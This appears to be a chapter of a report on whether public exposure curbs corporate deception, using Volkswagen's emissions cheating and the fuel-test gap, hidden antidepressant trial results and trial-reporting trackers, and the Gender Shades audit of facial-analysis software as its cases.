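The scandal also hurt German car makers that had nothing to do with Volkswagen's software. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) compared changes in these makers' American sales after the scandal with changes in non-German makers' sales, and estimated what buyers were willing to pay. Buyers valued the other German makers' cars at $2,057 less on average, and annual sales of those cars fell by 34.6%.

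This effect is large, but it is a poor general deterrent. A German rival lost sales because of Volkswagen's conduct, whether or not its own cars were clean. That gave it a strong reason to want Volkswagen policed but only a weak one to be more honest itself, since honesty did not protect its sales. Shared blame might lead an industry to set common standards or report its worst members, but members may also decide that they will suffer for each other's lies anyway.

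Diesel cars got cleaner, though it is hard to say how much publicity contributed. The scandal clearly prompted two changes in testing. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices from then on, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen also had to agree to test its cars on the road with the same kind of portable equipment used to catch it.

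In Europe the problem was much wider than one company. Across the 11 markets that Anenberg and colleagues studied, which included the European Union, diesel cars and vans that had passed laboratory tests emitted on average 2.3 times the nitrogen oxide limits in real use. Europe then introduced an on-road test, mandatory for most new cars after September 2019, and diesels approved under it have proved much cleaner on the road than the previous generation. Work on this test began before the Volkswagen scandal. In October 2014, eleven months before the EPA's notice, the ICCT (2014) was using data from members of a European Commission working group that was working to add on-road testing to the rules. The scandal may have hurried that group or led it to propose stricter rules, but makers would have had to meet some version of the test even if nobody had caught Volkswagen.

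Publicity had a more direct effect on what people bought. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) note in *From Laboratory to Road* that diesel's share of new registrations in Europe fell after the scandal. That would have reduced nitrogen oxide emissions even if no maker had improved its engines.

### A gap that anyone could look up

Every new car in Europe has official figures for fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions. The two are nearly interchangeable, because almost all the carbon in the fuel leaves the exhaust as carbon dioxide. In 2012 the ICCT started comparing official figures with drivers' actual fuel consumption, using data on 28,000 cars from a German website where motorists log their fuel. From 2013 it published annual updates titled *From Laboratory to Road*, adding fuel-card records, magazine tests and surveys from other countries.

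The January 2019 edition of the study by Tietge and colleagues used data on 1.3 million cars in eight countries. It defines the gap as the percentage by which real emissions exceed the official figure. The gap rose from 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for cars from 2017, levelling off after 2015. People who log their fuel on a website may not be typical drivers, but the results matched a survey designed to represent the German population. Official emissions fell by 30% over those years, while the estimate for real driving fell by only 10%. The gap cost a typical motorist about €400 a year in unexpected fuel, and in 2016 it cost governments in 11 countries about €10 billion in revenue from taxes tied to official emissions.

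Much of the gap came from how makers prepared for the test. The car runs on rollers, and technicians set their resistance beforehand to imitate air and tyre drag on a real road. Makers supplied the drag figures, and independent laboratories measured higher drag. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that the makers' figures explained more than a third of the gap, and another that tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory procedure explained more than half. Air conditioning also stayed off during the test. The gap tended to jump when a maker redesigned a model, which is consistent with engineers designing for the test.

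Exploiting Europe's loose test procedure was mostly legal, whereas Volkswagen had broken a law that the EPA could enforce by stopping sales. A European maker that exploited the procedure printed the number the law required, and that number accurately reported the test result. It misled buyers only because they took it as a forecast of fuel use on the road. The ICCT could publish the gap between test and road figures every year without giving a regulator grounds to act against anyone.

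Makers also had good reason to let the gap grow. In 2009 the European Union introduced mandatory limits on the average official emissions of each maker's new cars, with penalties for exceeding them. Official emissions had been falling by about 1% a year and then began to fall by about 3%. A gram saved through test preparation counted as much towards the target as a gram saved by a better engine, and was often cheaper. Tietge and colleagues point out that this penalised makers with realistic figures, because they had to spend more to reach the same target. A maker that responded to the ICCT's reports by publishing realistic figures would have looked worse to buyers and moved closer to a fine.

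The fuel-consumption gap cost customers €400 a year, but they had little reason to punish one car maker by switching to another, because the gap affected the whole industry. If two cars both use 40% more fuel than advertised, the official figures still rank them correctly. Company-car drivers, who the researchers assume make up about half of the new-car market, also have less reason to save fuel. Studies of reputational penalties suggest that customers punish companies that harm them, but to punish deception, customers also need an honest competitor to switch to.

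The fuel-consumption gap grew less in the United States, which ICCT researchers attribute to independent checks on cars already in use, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). This supports the view that checks mattered more than publicity.

The European gap stopped growing just after the Volkswagen scandal, so publicity may have had some effect. Tietge and colleagues list greater scrutiny as one possible reason. But makers had also met their 2015 targets early and did not face new ones until 2020. They may have exhausted the loopholes in the old test, or delayed new models until the new test arrived. Falling diesel sales also helped, because diesels had larger gaps than petrol cars. The researchers could not separate these causes, and the gap was still close to 40%.

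### A new test and a meter in every car

A new laboratory test narrowed the gap. It has a longer and faster driving cycle than the old procedure, which dated from the 1990s or earlier, and has applied to new models since September 2017 and to all new cars since September 2018. The United Nations body that writes vehicle rules adopted the test in March 2014, before the Volkswagen scandal, so the scandal cannot have been the reason for it. However, years of evidence about the gap probably strengthened the case for using it.

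Since 2021, new cars in the European Union have also had to carry a meter that records fuel, electricity and distance. Garages and inspectors read the meters, with the owner's consent, and makers and governments pass the data to the Commission. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used readings from about 8 million cars, together with the German motorists' logs. The table shows its results and a 2024 figure from *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by Transport & Environment (T&E), a group that campaigns for cleaner transport.

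| Year of registration | Laboratory test | Gap for combustion cars, drivers' logs | Gap for combustion cars, meters | Gap for plug-in hybrids, meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 4% | – | – |
| 2016 | Old | 37% | – | – |
| 2018 | New | 8% | – | – |
| 2021 | New | 11% | 18% | 265% |
| 2023 | New | 12% | 19% | 401% |
| 2024 | New | – | – | 500% |

For ordinary petrol and diesel cars, the new test cut the gap between official fuel consumption and drivers' logs from 37% to 8% within two years. Five years of ICCT reports had not done so. The official figures had become more realistic, but the cars themselves had barely changed. The more accurate figures helped buyers and tax offices, but average on-road emissions from new cars with a combustion engine fell by only 1% between 2018 and 2023.

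The gap has also begun to widen again. Official emissions of new cars with an engine fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, compared with 1% on the road. Peter Mock of the ICCT warned in 2017 that the new test contained loopholes. He wanted Europe to limit the gap between official and real fuel consumption, as it already did for air pollutants. Cars now have to meet a limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, but only the laboratory figure for carbon dioxide counts towards a maker's target.

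ACEA, the European car makers' association, called the data in the ICCT's 2024 report, which came from drivers' logs, "not fully representative", according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. ACEA was right, but the error favoured the makers, because the meters recorded a fuel-consumption gap about seven percentage points larger than the logs did.

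Plug-in hybrids have by far the largest gap. They run on a battery charged from a socket, and on petrol or diesel once it is empty. Regulators calculate the official figure by assuming that drivers cover a certain share of their distance on electricity, called the utility factor. Suppose a car emits 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on petrol and almost nothing on its battery. With a utility factor of 80%, its official figure is 30 grams. If its owner seldom plugs it in and drives only 30% of the distance on electricity, it emits 105 grams. T&E found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 145 grams on the road, against 24 in the official figures. Conventional cars averaged 169.

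The low official figure is worth a lot of money. *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026) explains that a maker that exceeds its target pays €95 for every gram over, multiplied by the number of new cars it registers that year. For a maker that sells a million cars a year, a tenth of them plug-in hybrids, counting each hybrid at 24 grams instead of 145 lowers the average by about 12 grams. If the maker would otherwise miss its target by at least that much, it saves about €1.15 billion a year, more than any plausible amount of bad press about plug-in hybrids would cost it.

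European law provides for corrections. The Commission must assess by the end of 2026 whether it can use the meter data to adjust each maker's official average, but the adjustments would not begin until 2030. A lower utility factor for newly approved plug-in hybrids was due sooner, on 29 November 2026. T&E reported that car makers were lobbying through ACEA to cancel a planned tightening of the factor. Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* that on 28 November the Commission proposed postponing the change until January 2030, saying that this would preserve continuity and consistency. The postponement would cover plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, and a committee is due to vote on it on 8 December. By the time of the proposal, the European Environment Agency was already publishing the results from 9.9 million vehicles'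 meters on its website.

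## Drug makers: hidden trial results and the trackers that name companies

A drug company can mislead doctors by publishing only the trials in which its drug did well, even if every article is accurate. Researchers call this selective publication. If a new drug beats a placebo in three of six trials and the company publishes only those three, a doctor who searches the journals will see only successes. A company can also publish a failed trial so that it looks like a success, usually by leading with a measurement that happened to come out well.

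A company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug has to submit its trials, whatever the results. The FDA's files therefore contain a nearly complete list of trials, which researchers can compare with the ones doctors see in journals.

### Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran Study 329, a trial of its antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil or Seroxat) with 275 adolescents who had depression. The trial's protocol, the plan that researchers write before a trial starts, listed eight measures of success, and paroxetine beat the placebo on none of them. A 2001 article in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* nonetheless presented the drug as effective and well tolerated, relying largely on measures that were not in the protocol.

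Documents from litigation later showed that a writer at a medical communications company had produced all the article's drafts, with limited input from the named authors, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a paper on industry ghostwriting. She was thanked in the fine print for "editorial assistance". SmithKline Beecham then sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, a use the FDA had not approved.

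An internal document from 1998, made public only in early 2004, showed that the company knew paroxetine had not worked in minors and planned to publish the favourable parts of Study 329. That June, New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data, as *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts. GSK settled within three months for $2.5 million and agreed to post its trial results online. In 2007 the BBC's *Panorama* used litigation documents in a programme about the study. In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to federal charges and agreed to pay $3 billion. The case covered the promotion of paroxetine for under-18s, the marketing of other drugs and missing safety data on a diabetes drug, so only part of that sum was a penalty for misleading people about paroxetine in adolescents.

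The New York settlement was small, but it required GSK to post trial results that outsiders could check. Sugarman, Loree and colleagues used these results in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (2014) to assess paroxetine on all its trials, published or not.

In 2015 independent researchers published a reanalysis of Study 329, working from the original case report forms (the records doctors fill in for each patient) for about a third of the participants. Some entries that the company had filed under vague labels such as "mood lability" described suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The reanalysis concluded that the trial had not shown that the drug was effective or safe. It also found a "clinically significant" increase in suicidal thoughts and actions among participants on the drug, according to Gizmodo.

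The journal did not retract the article. It published an expression of concern, which warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it, only in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times, some favourably, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that a judge has since dismissed the lawsuit, which sought to force a retraction.

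Exposure therefore led to a legal settlement that changed GSK's conduct, but the false claim stayed in print. GSK could pay its fine without correcting the article, because it belonged to a journal and listed university professors as its authors. GSK, the journal and the professors could each leave the correction to the others.

### The regulator's files against the journals

A 2008 study measured how often unfavorable trial results were hidden or made to look positive. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his co-authors compared the agency's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials in its files positive, or 51%, and companies had published 37 of those 38. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only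 three were published as negative or questionable. A doctor reading the journals would have found 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, looked positive.

The distortion also varied by drug. Companies had published every trial of fluoxetine but only a third of the bupropion trials, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. Two drugs looked about 10% less effective in the FDA's data than in the journals, and two others looked about 40% less effective. Doctors who used the journals to choose between antidepressants could therefore have picked the wrong one, as well as expected too much of all of them.

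*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier analysis for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The table gives the main results. "Openly reported" means a journal article agreed with the FDA's verdict on the trial. The effect size is the difference in average improvement between drug and placebo, divided by the spread of patients' scores, so a larger number means a more effective drug.

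| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive trials openly reported | nearly 100% | 100% |
| Other trials openly reported | 11% (4 of 37) | 47% (7 of 15) |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The follow-up classified the older trials slightly differently, which is why it counts four openly reported failures instead of three.)

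Companies reported failures much more openly than before, but still hid or disguised more than half of them. The odds of open reporting were 6.6 times higher for the newer trials, but the sample is small and the data are consistent with anything from 1.6 to 26 times. The exaggeration in the journals fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared for the newer drugs when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. That comparison makes the companies look better than they should, though, because the FDA tends to approve the doses that did well.

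All eight hidden or disguised trials concerned two drugs. Five tested vilazodone, approved in 2011, and one review called them "astonishingly unfavorable". Without them, vilazodone's effect size was 0.28 in the journals, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's files. The other three tested desvenlafaxine, approved in 2008. One was never published, and the company combined the other two in one article, using a different statistical method that produced a positive result. For the two drugs approved in 2013, every trial was published in a form that matched the FDA's verdict.

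### How much the 2007 law explains

Several things changed between the older drugs and the newer ones. The US government had opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many companies ignored it. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its sponsor (the company or institution responsible for it) had registered it beforehand. In 2005 registrations rose by 73% within five months. A 2007 US law made registration mandatory for many trials and required their sponsors to post summary results.

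Turner and colleagues think these policies played a major role. But they point out that antidepressants were under unusual scrutiny, including from lawsuits and their own 2008 article, and that reporting might have improved substantially without the law.

In their list of the 30 newer trials, six never appeared in a journal, and none of them has a registry number. All 22 trials with a number reached a journal, although two did so in the misleading combined article. This fits the idea that a company finds it harder to withhold a trial's results once the public knows the trial exists. It does not prove the idea, because trials that ran before registration became routine would lack a number anyway, and attitudes were changing over the same years.

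For neurological and psychiatric drugs, *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials covered by the 2007 law with earlier ones. The share with results on the registry rose from 10% to 100%. Before the law, companies had left 10 of 29 unsuccessful trials unpublished and misrepresented another 7. Afterwards they published all 6 unsuccessful trials, but misrepresented 1. Six is a very small sample, and the study covered only trials that supported an approval. Companies have a particular reason to comply in those trials because, like Volkswagen with its 2016 models, they need the regulator's approval. The law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026) explains that a company applying to market a drug must certify that it has met the registry's requirements.

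Compliance is much worse across trials in general. In April, the FDA (2026) announced an internal analysis, which found that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. The agency had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* objects that, in its lawyers' experience, most failures come from poor internal processes and few from a wish to hide something. Both explanations could be right about different sponsors, and the registry can't be used to tell them apart, because the results are missing in either case.

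According to McDermott, the law allows the FDA to fine a sponsor that ignores a formal notice for 30 days $10,000 for each further day, or $3.65 million a year. But since 2013 the agency had sent only 232 preliminary notices and eight formal ones, and it had not fined anyone. The penalties column in a table on the agency's website, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, was empty in July 2026.

The FDA (2024) explained its reluctance to impose fines in a reply to campaigners. To impose one, it must gather evidence, find witnesses and prove the violation before an administrative judge, and the sponsor can then appeal twice. The FDA prefers to spend its limited staff time on matters with a more direct effect on public health. It also argued that letters work, because sponsors had resolved all five cases in which it had by then sent a formal notice. The campaign group UAEM, which wants more enforcement,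 agrees that the notices have been highly successful.

A personal letter from an agency with the power to fine seems to work, then, even when the agency has never used that power. But few sponsors get one, and the FDA still sends them only a few at a time. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the latest went to the drug makers Duchesnay and Addex in October. One letter to Duchesnay concerned a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents.

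### Naming sponsors every week

The FDA was not publicly tracking who complied, so researchers at Oxford's Bennett Institute did. Their website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, one of the institute's TrialsTracker projects, uses data from the American registry to list each sponsor's overdue trials and how many days late they are. It also ranks the sponsors and totals the fines that the government could have imposed. That total had passed $5 billion by the time of the 2022 antidepressant study. The institute was still updating the site weekly in November 2026.

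A similar tracker for the European Union's older registry started in 2018. Sponsors had posted results for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials that were due, according to Endpoints News' *Pharma companies outperform institutions in European clinical trial reporting*. Companies had reported 68% of theirs, compared with 11% for universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors. If the profit motive explained most missing results, one would expect companies to have the lower rate. Large drug companies have staff whose job is to meet reporting deadlines, while a university may not know how many trials its doctors have registered.

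Some universities responded strongly after the tracker named them. A committee of the British Parliament took up the figures and wrote to universities in January 2019, telling them to improve. By May 2021, the main non-commercial sponsors in the UK had posted results for 94% of their due trials on the European registry. The figure was 69% in Belgium, 58% in Germany, and lower in France, Spain and the Netherlands. The tracker named sponsors in all these countries, so naming alone does not explain the difference, and pressure from members of parliament probably explains part of it.

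British universities reported far less on the American registry. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, in October 2020, thirty leading universities had posted no results there for 1,468 trials, about 90% of those due. The researchers counted only four of these trials as subject to the American law, though a court ruling that year had extended the law to older trials and probably raised that number. International guidance said the universities should report the rest too, but no law required it and the American tracker did not list them as overdue. The universities clearly knew how to post results, since most of them did so where a public list showed which of their results were overdue and politicians were reading it.

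Other evidence also suggests sponsors respond to a clear duty and a direct reminder. Regulators in six European countries began prompting sponsors for missing results, an effort campaigners called "remarkably successful", according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. Four other national regulators were doing little or nothing. BMJ Group's *Better adherence is required for greater research transparency, say researchers* (2026) reports that, in a study of research on medicines already on sale in Europe, disclosure was particularly poor where regulators only recommended it.

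The progress did not carry over to Europe's new registry, which came with a new law in 2022. A 2026 study found that, of the registry's first 234 trials with results due, 116 had reported on time, 20 had reported late and 98 had published nothing of substance. Bruckner, who led the study and runs the campaign group TranspariMED, calls the findings "a nasty surprise" in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*. Sponsors had a firmer legal duty than before, and national regulators could fine them, but nobody had yet built a public list of who was late.

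Regulators responded quickly after these figures were published. Twenty health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) on 15 June 2026, and EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) followed on 2 July. The network had begun to email sponsors about missing results and had given national regulators a way to monitor them. It also planned to publish the number of trials with results by the end of the year. TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results* praised the quick reply but noted that the public still could not see which sponsors were late. It is too early to know whether the emails have raised compliance.

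### Letters about 58 trials

The trackers check whether trial results are available. COMPare, a project run by some of the same Oxford researchers, tried to correct a subtler kind of misreporting.

Before a trial, researchers are supposed to state which outcomes they will measure, such as a depression score after eight weeks. If they choose afterwards, they can often find a favourable one. Suppose a useless drug is compared with a placebo on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reporting only that outcome makes the drug look effective, which is much the same problem as in Study 329.

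For several months from October 2015, the COMPare team checked every new trial in five leading medical journals against its registry entry or protocol. All five endorsed a guideline requiring authors to report the outcomes they planned and to declare any changes. The 67 trial reports left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosure, according to the summary in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials.

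Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report in *COMPare* that the journals published 23 of the 58 letters, with a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Some editors misunderstood the guideline that their own journals endorsed, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* warned its readers against relying on COMPare's assessments. In a companion paper on the trial authors' replies, Goldacre and colleagues found that many of these authors also defended practices that the guideline forbids.

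The editors had some reason for caution. Registry entries can be vague or out of date, and the team could find public pre-trial protocols for fewer than half of the 67 trials. Deciding whether an outcome has changed therefore takes judgement, and those accused can dispute it. But the editors were also judging complaints about their own work, and they decided whether their journals printed corrections. No parliament or funder was pressing them. A university with an overdue trial could clear its name by uploading the results, but a journal that accepted COMPare's criticism would have had to admit that its checks had failed.

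Little evidence suggests that the letters solved the problem. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) examined large late-stage trials that leading journals published between January 2016 and June 2017, mostly after COMPare had finished its checks. In 74% of them, at least one result in the article differed from the registry. This measure is broader than COMPare's, and some of the differences may be minor, so the two studies do not show a trend.

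### Why a list makes silence visible

To report on a hidden trial, journalists need a source who knows about it. The exposure of Study 329 depended on internal documents and lawsuits, and it revealed nothing about trials whose documents stayed in the company's files. A registry removes the need for a leak because the sponsor announces the trial before anyone knows the result, when it has no reason to hide the trial. Once the reporting deadline has passed, anyone can see whether the results are missing.

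In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a firm can benefit from silence because outsiders cannot tell whether it has bad news or no news. With a trial registry, outsiders can tell from an entry's completion date that the sponsor has a result, though not whether it is bad. They also know whom to ask and can count how often each sponsor leaves results unreported. Similarly, if an AI developer has promised a safety report with every major model, outsiders can notice when one is missing.

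Sponsors can still avoid exposure if they control what goes on the list. Just under 30% of the trials marked as completed on the older European registry gave no completion date, so nobody could tell when their results were due, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Half of EU clinical trials not complying with guidelines, study finds*. Some sponsors labelled finished trials as ongoing. On the new registry, Bruckner's team found 47 documents submitted as results that omitted a main outcome, the number of participants or both. In some cases the team could not tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. A tracker that only checked for a file would have counted those trials as reported. American officials review submissions, often several times, before accepting them, and the US spends up to $14.5 million a year on these reviews.

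## Facial-analysis software: the Gender Shades audit and its follow-up

A company that sells software over the internet can replace a faulty version for all its customers at once, whereas correcting a journal article requires persuading its editors. In 2017 and 2018, researchers measured the same flaw in three companies' facial-analysis software before and after publicising it, and found that it had shrunk in all three. Few other exposures of AI products have such clear before-and-after figures.

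Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii each sold a gender classifier, software that labels a photographed face as male or female. The companies had not explicitly lied about accuracy. None gave accuracy figures in its documentation, and Megvii's terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. But none of the classifiers worked about equally well on everyone, though a buyer could reasonably have assumed that they did.

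### Photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians

Joy Buolamwini came across the problem as a graduate student at MIT, while building an art installation that tracked people's faces with commercial software. The software was so unreliable on darker skin that a lighter-skinned colleague had to demonstrate the installation, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*.

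The usual test photographs could not show how common such failures were, because about 80% of the people in one standard set and 86% in another had lighter skin. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) therefore built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the upper three points as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the new set, compared with 4% and 7% of the older ones.

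In spring 2017 they ran the photographs through the three classifiers. The table shows the percentage of faces that each one got wrong.

| Company | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Two of the classifiers had an error rate of about 47% for women with the darkest skin, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Yet each company could truthfully have advertised an overall accuracy of at least 88%.

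Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the difference, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of consistent quality and the members' skin tones varied widely. Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned women.

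### Private notice, then names

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the paper to the three companies with the company names removed. The public version named all three, and the *New York Times* reported on it on 9 February 2018. Computer-security researchers often disclose flaws in the same way, telling the maker privately, allowing time for a repair, and then publishing whether or not the repair is finished.

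IBM acted within those seven weeks. Ruchir Puri, a senior IBM scientist, said he had replied "pretty much right away", according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). By the time the findings became public, IBM had results for a new version, and Buolamwini presented them alongside her own. Advance notice thus gave a company the chance to have a fix ready when the findings came out. But all three companies received notice, so it is unclear from this case whether they would have done less without it.

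### The repeat test

Raji and Buolamwini (2019, *Actionable Auditing*) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same photographs, which the researchers had not shared with any company. They also tested Amazon and a small firm called Kairos, which the first audit had not named. In the table, the error gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a classifier's error rates for the groups it handled worst and best. The days run from the private notice to the release of a new version.

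| Company | Days to new version | Error for darker women, 2017 | Error for darker women, 2018 | Error gap, 2017 | Error gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 189 | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 190 | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 66 | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | – | – | 22.5% | – | 22.5 |
| Amazon | – | – | 31.4% | – | 31.4 |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell the most at Megvii, by 30.4 percentage points. IBM was the quickest to release a new version but improved the least, by 17.7 points, and its classifier still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women.

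The repeat test also provided an independent check on the companies' claims about their repairs. Microsoft had announced that it had cut errors on darker-skinned people by "up to 20 times". Raji and Buolamwini's figures show a fourteenfold fall for darker-skinned women, which is reasonably close. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the audit, about a fifth of the 17.0% that the researchers measured. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, while the researchers counted every answer.

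### How much the audit explains

The three named companies improved, while the two unnamed ones were, in Buolamwini's words about Amazon, "where their competitors were a year ago". This suggests that naming worked but does not establish it, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women might have been 31% all along, or it might have been falling as fast as the named companies' rates from a higher starting point. The sample is also small, at five companies, and the researchers did not choose them at random. They picked the first three partly for their market share, Amazon because police forces used its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit.

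IBM's improvement is the hardest to credit to the audit. In February 2018 Puri told MIT that IBM had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model "isn't specifically a response to" Buolamwini's paper. If so, the work began about half a year before IBM received the paper. Puri added that IBM had tried to address her questions directly, so the audit may have shaped how IBM tested the model and when the company released it.

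The case is stronger for Microsoft, which said its update addressed recent concerns about this flaw. It had other reasons to act, though. Gebru, one of its critics, had joined its research staff by the time the paper came out. The company also announced the update while it was being criticized for a contract with US immigration enforcement, according to PCMag's *Microsoft tweaks facial-recognition tech to combat bias* (2018). That dispute may have affected the timing, although Microsoft must have begun collecting the new data earlier.

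Megvii improved its classifier the most but gave the least explanation. Fortune (2018) reported on 27 June that Megvii had not publicly said whether it planned to improve the classifier. According to Raji and Buolamwini, Megvii released the new version that same day. They looked only at English-language statements and American news coverage, however, so Megvii may have said more in Chinese.

The improvements were concentrated where the audit had found the problem. Error rates for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points, but they had little room to fall further. The timing is stronger evidence of the audit's influence, because three competitors all released better versions within about six months of the notice. The audit very probably caused some of this improvement, most clearly at Microsoft, but the data cannot show how much.

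Kairos complicates the comparison between named and unnamed firms. Its founder responded to the first audit with an article about bias in the industry, but in August its software still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. In October the company released a new algorithm, which its chief executive said the research had inspired, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*. This looks like a slower form of general deterrence, and a test a few months later might have found a smaller difference between the two groups of firms.

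### Amazon disputes the findings

In summer 2018, Buolamwini wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, asking the company to stop supplying its facial software, Rekognition, to police. Amazon did not reply directly, and a retest a couple of months later found no improvement, though Microsoft had needed six months to improve its software. When the results became public in January 2019, Amazon attacked them.

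Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, set out the objections in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. One was that the researchers had tested an outdated version, because Amazon had made significant improvements in November. The researchers had tested all five companies' products on the same day in August, before the November version existed. The objection still mattered to anyone deciding whether to buy Rekognition in January.

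Wood also pointed out that the audit had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, while police use facial recognition, which looks for matching faces. A bad score on one does not prove a bad score on the other. Twenty-six researchers replied in an open letter that bias in one was nonetheless cause for concern in the other. The signatories included a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division and Yoshua Bengio, a recent winner of the Turing Award, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 facial-recognition algorithms. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. These results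 support the letter's general point but do not show how well Amazon's software worked.

Amazon's best objection was that the audit counted low-confidence errors the same as high-confidence ones. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, also argued that this overstated the problem. IBM's two figures, 3.5% and 17.0%, show how much it can matter whether low-confidence answers are counted. However, excluding them can also hide bias. In the first audit, IBM's software gave confidence scores near 1 for lighter-skinned people but often as low as 0.75 for darker-skinned women. A strict cut-off would leave out many of these women and make the software look less biased than it was. A fair report would give both the error rate above the cut-off and the share of each group that falls below it.

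Amazon said its own test, on more than 12,000 faces from six ethnic groups, found "no significant difference in accuracy". The blog post gave no error rates for any group, so readers could not compare Rekognition with its competitors. Outsiders also had to take Amazon's result on trust, although they could repeat the audit it was responding to.

The police had less reason to object than the suspects they were looking for, because a wrong match mainly harms the suspect, who is not Amazon's customer. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, searched about 350,000 mugshots with Rekognition. A systems analyst there defended the software to the Associated Press by saying that a human made the final decision.

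### The limits on police use in 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the facial-recognition market. Amazon announced that it would pause police use of its software for at least a year, and later extended the pause until further notice. Microsoft said it would not let police use its software until Congress passed a law regulating the technology.

The protests clearly determined the timing, since Amazon had been rejecting the audit's findings for more than a year. But the audit had given campaigners evidence. Amazon shareholders who wanted the company to stop selling facial recognition to police cited it, and so did Kamala Harris, then a senator, in letters to federal agencies. The audit was one influence among several. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union had run its own trial of Rekognition with 25,000 arrest photographs, and AWS had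 published a reply to that too.

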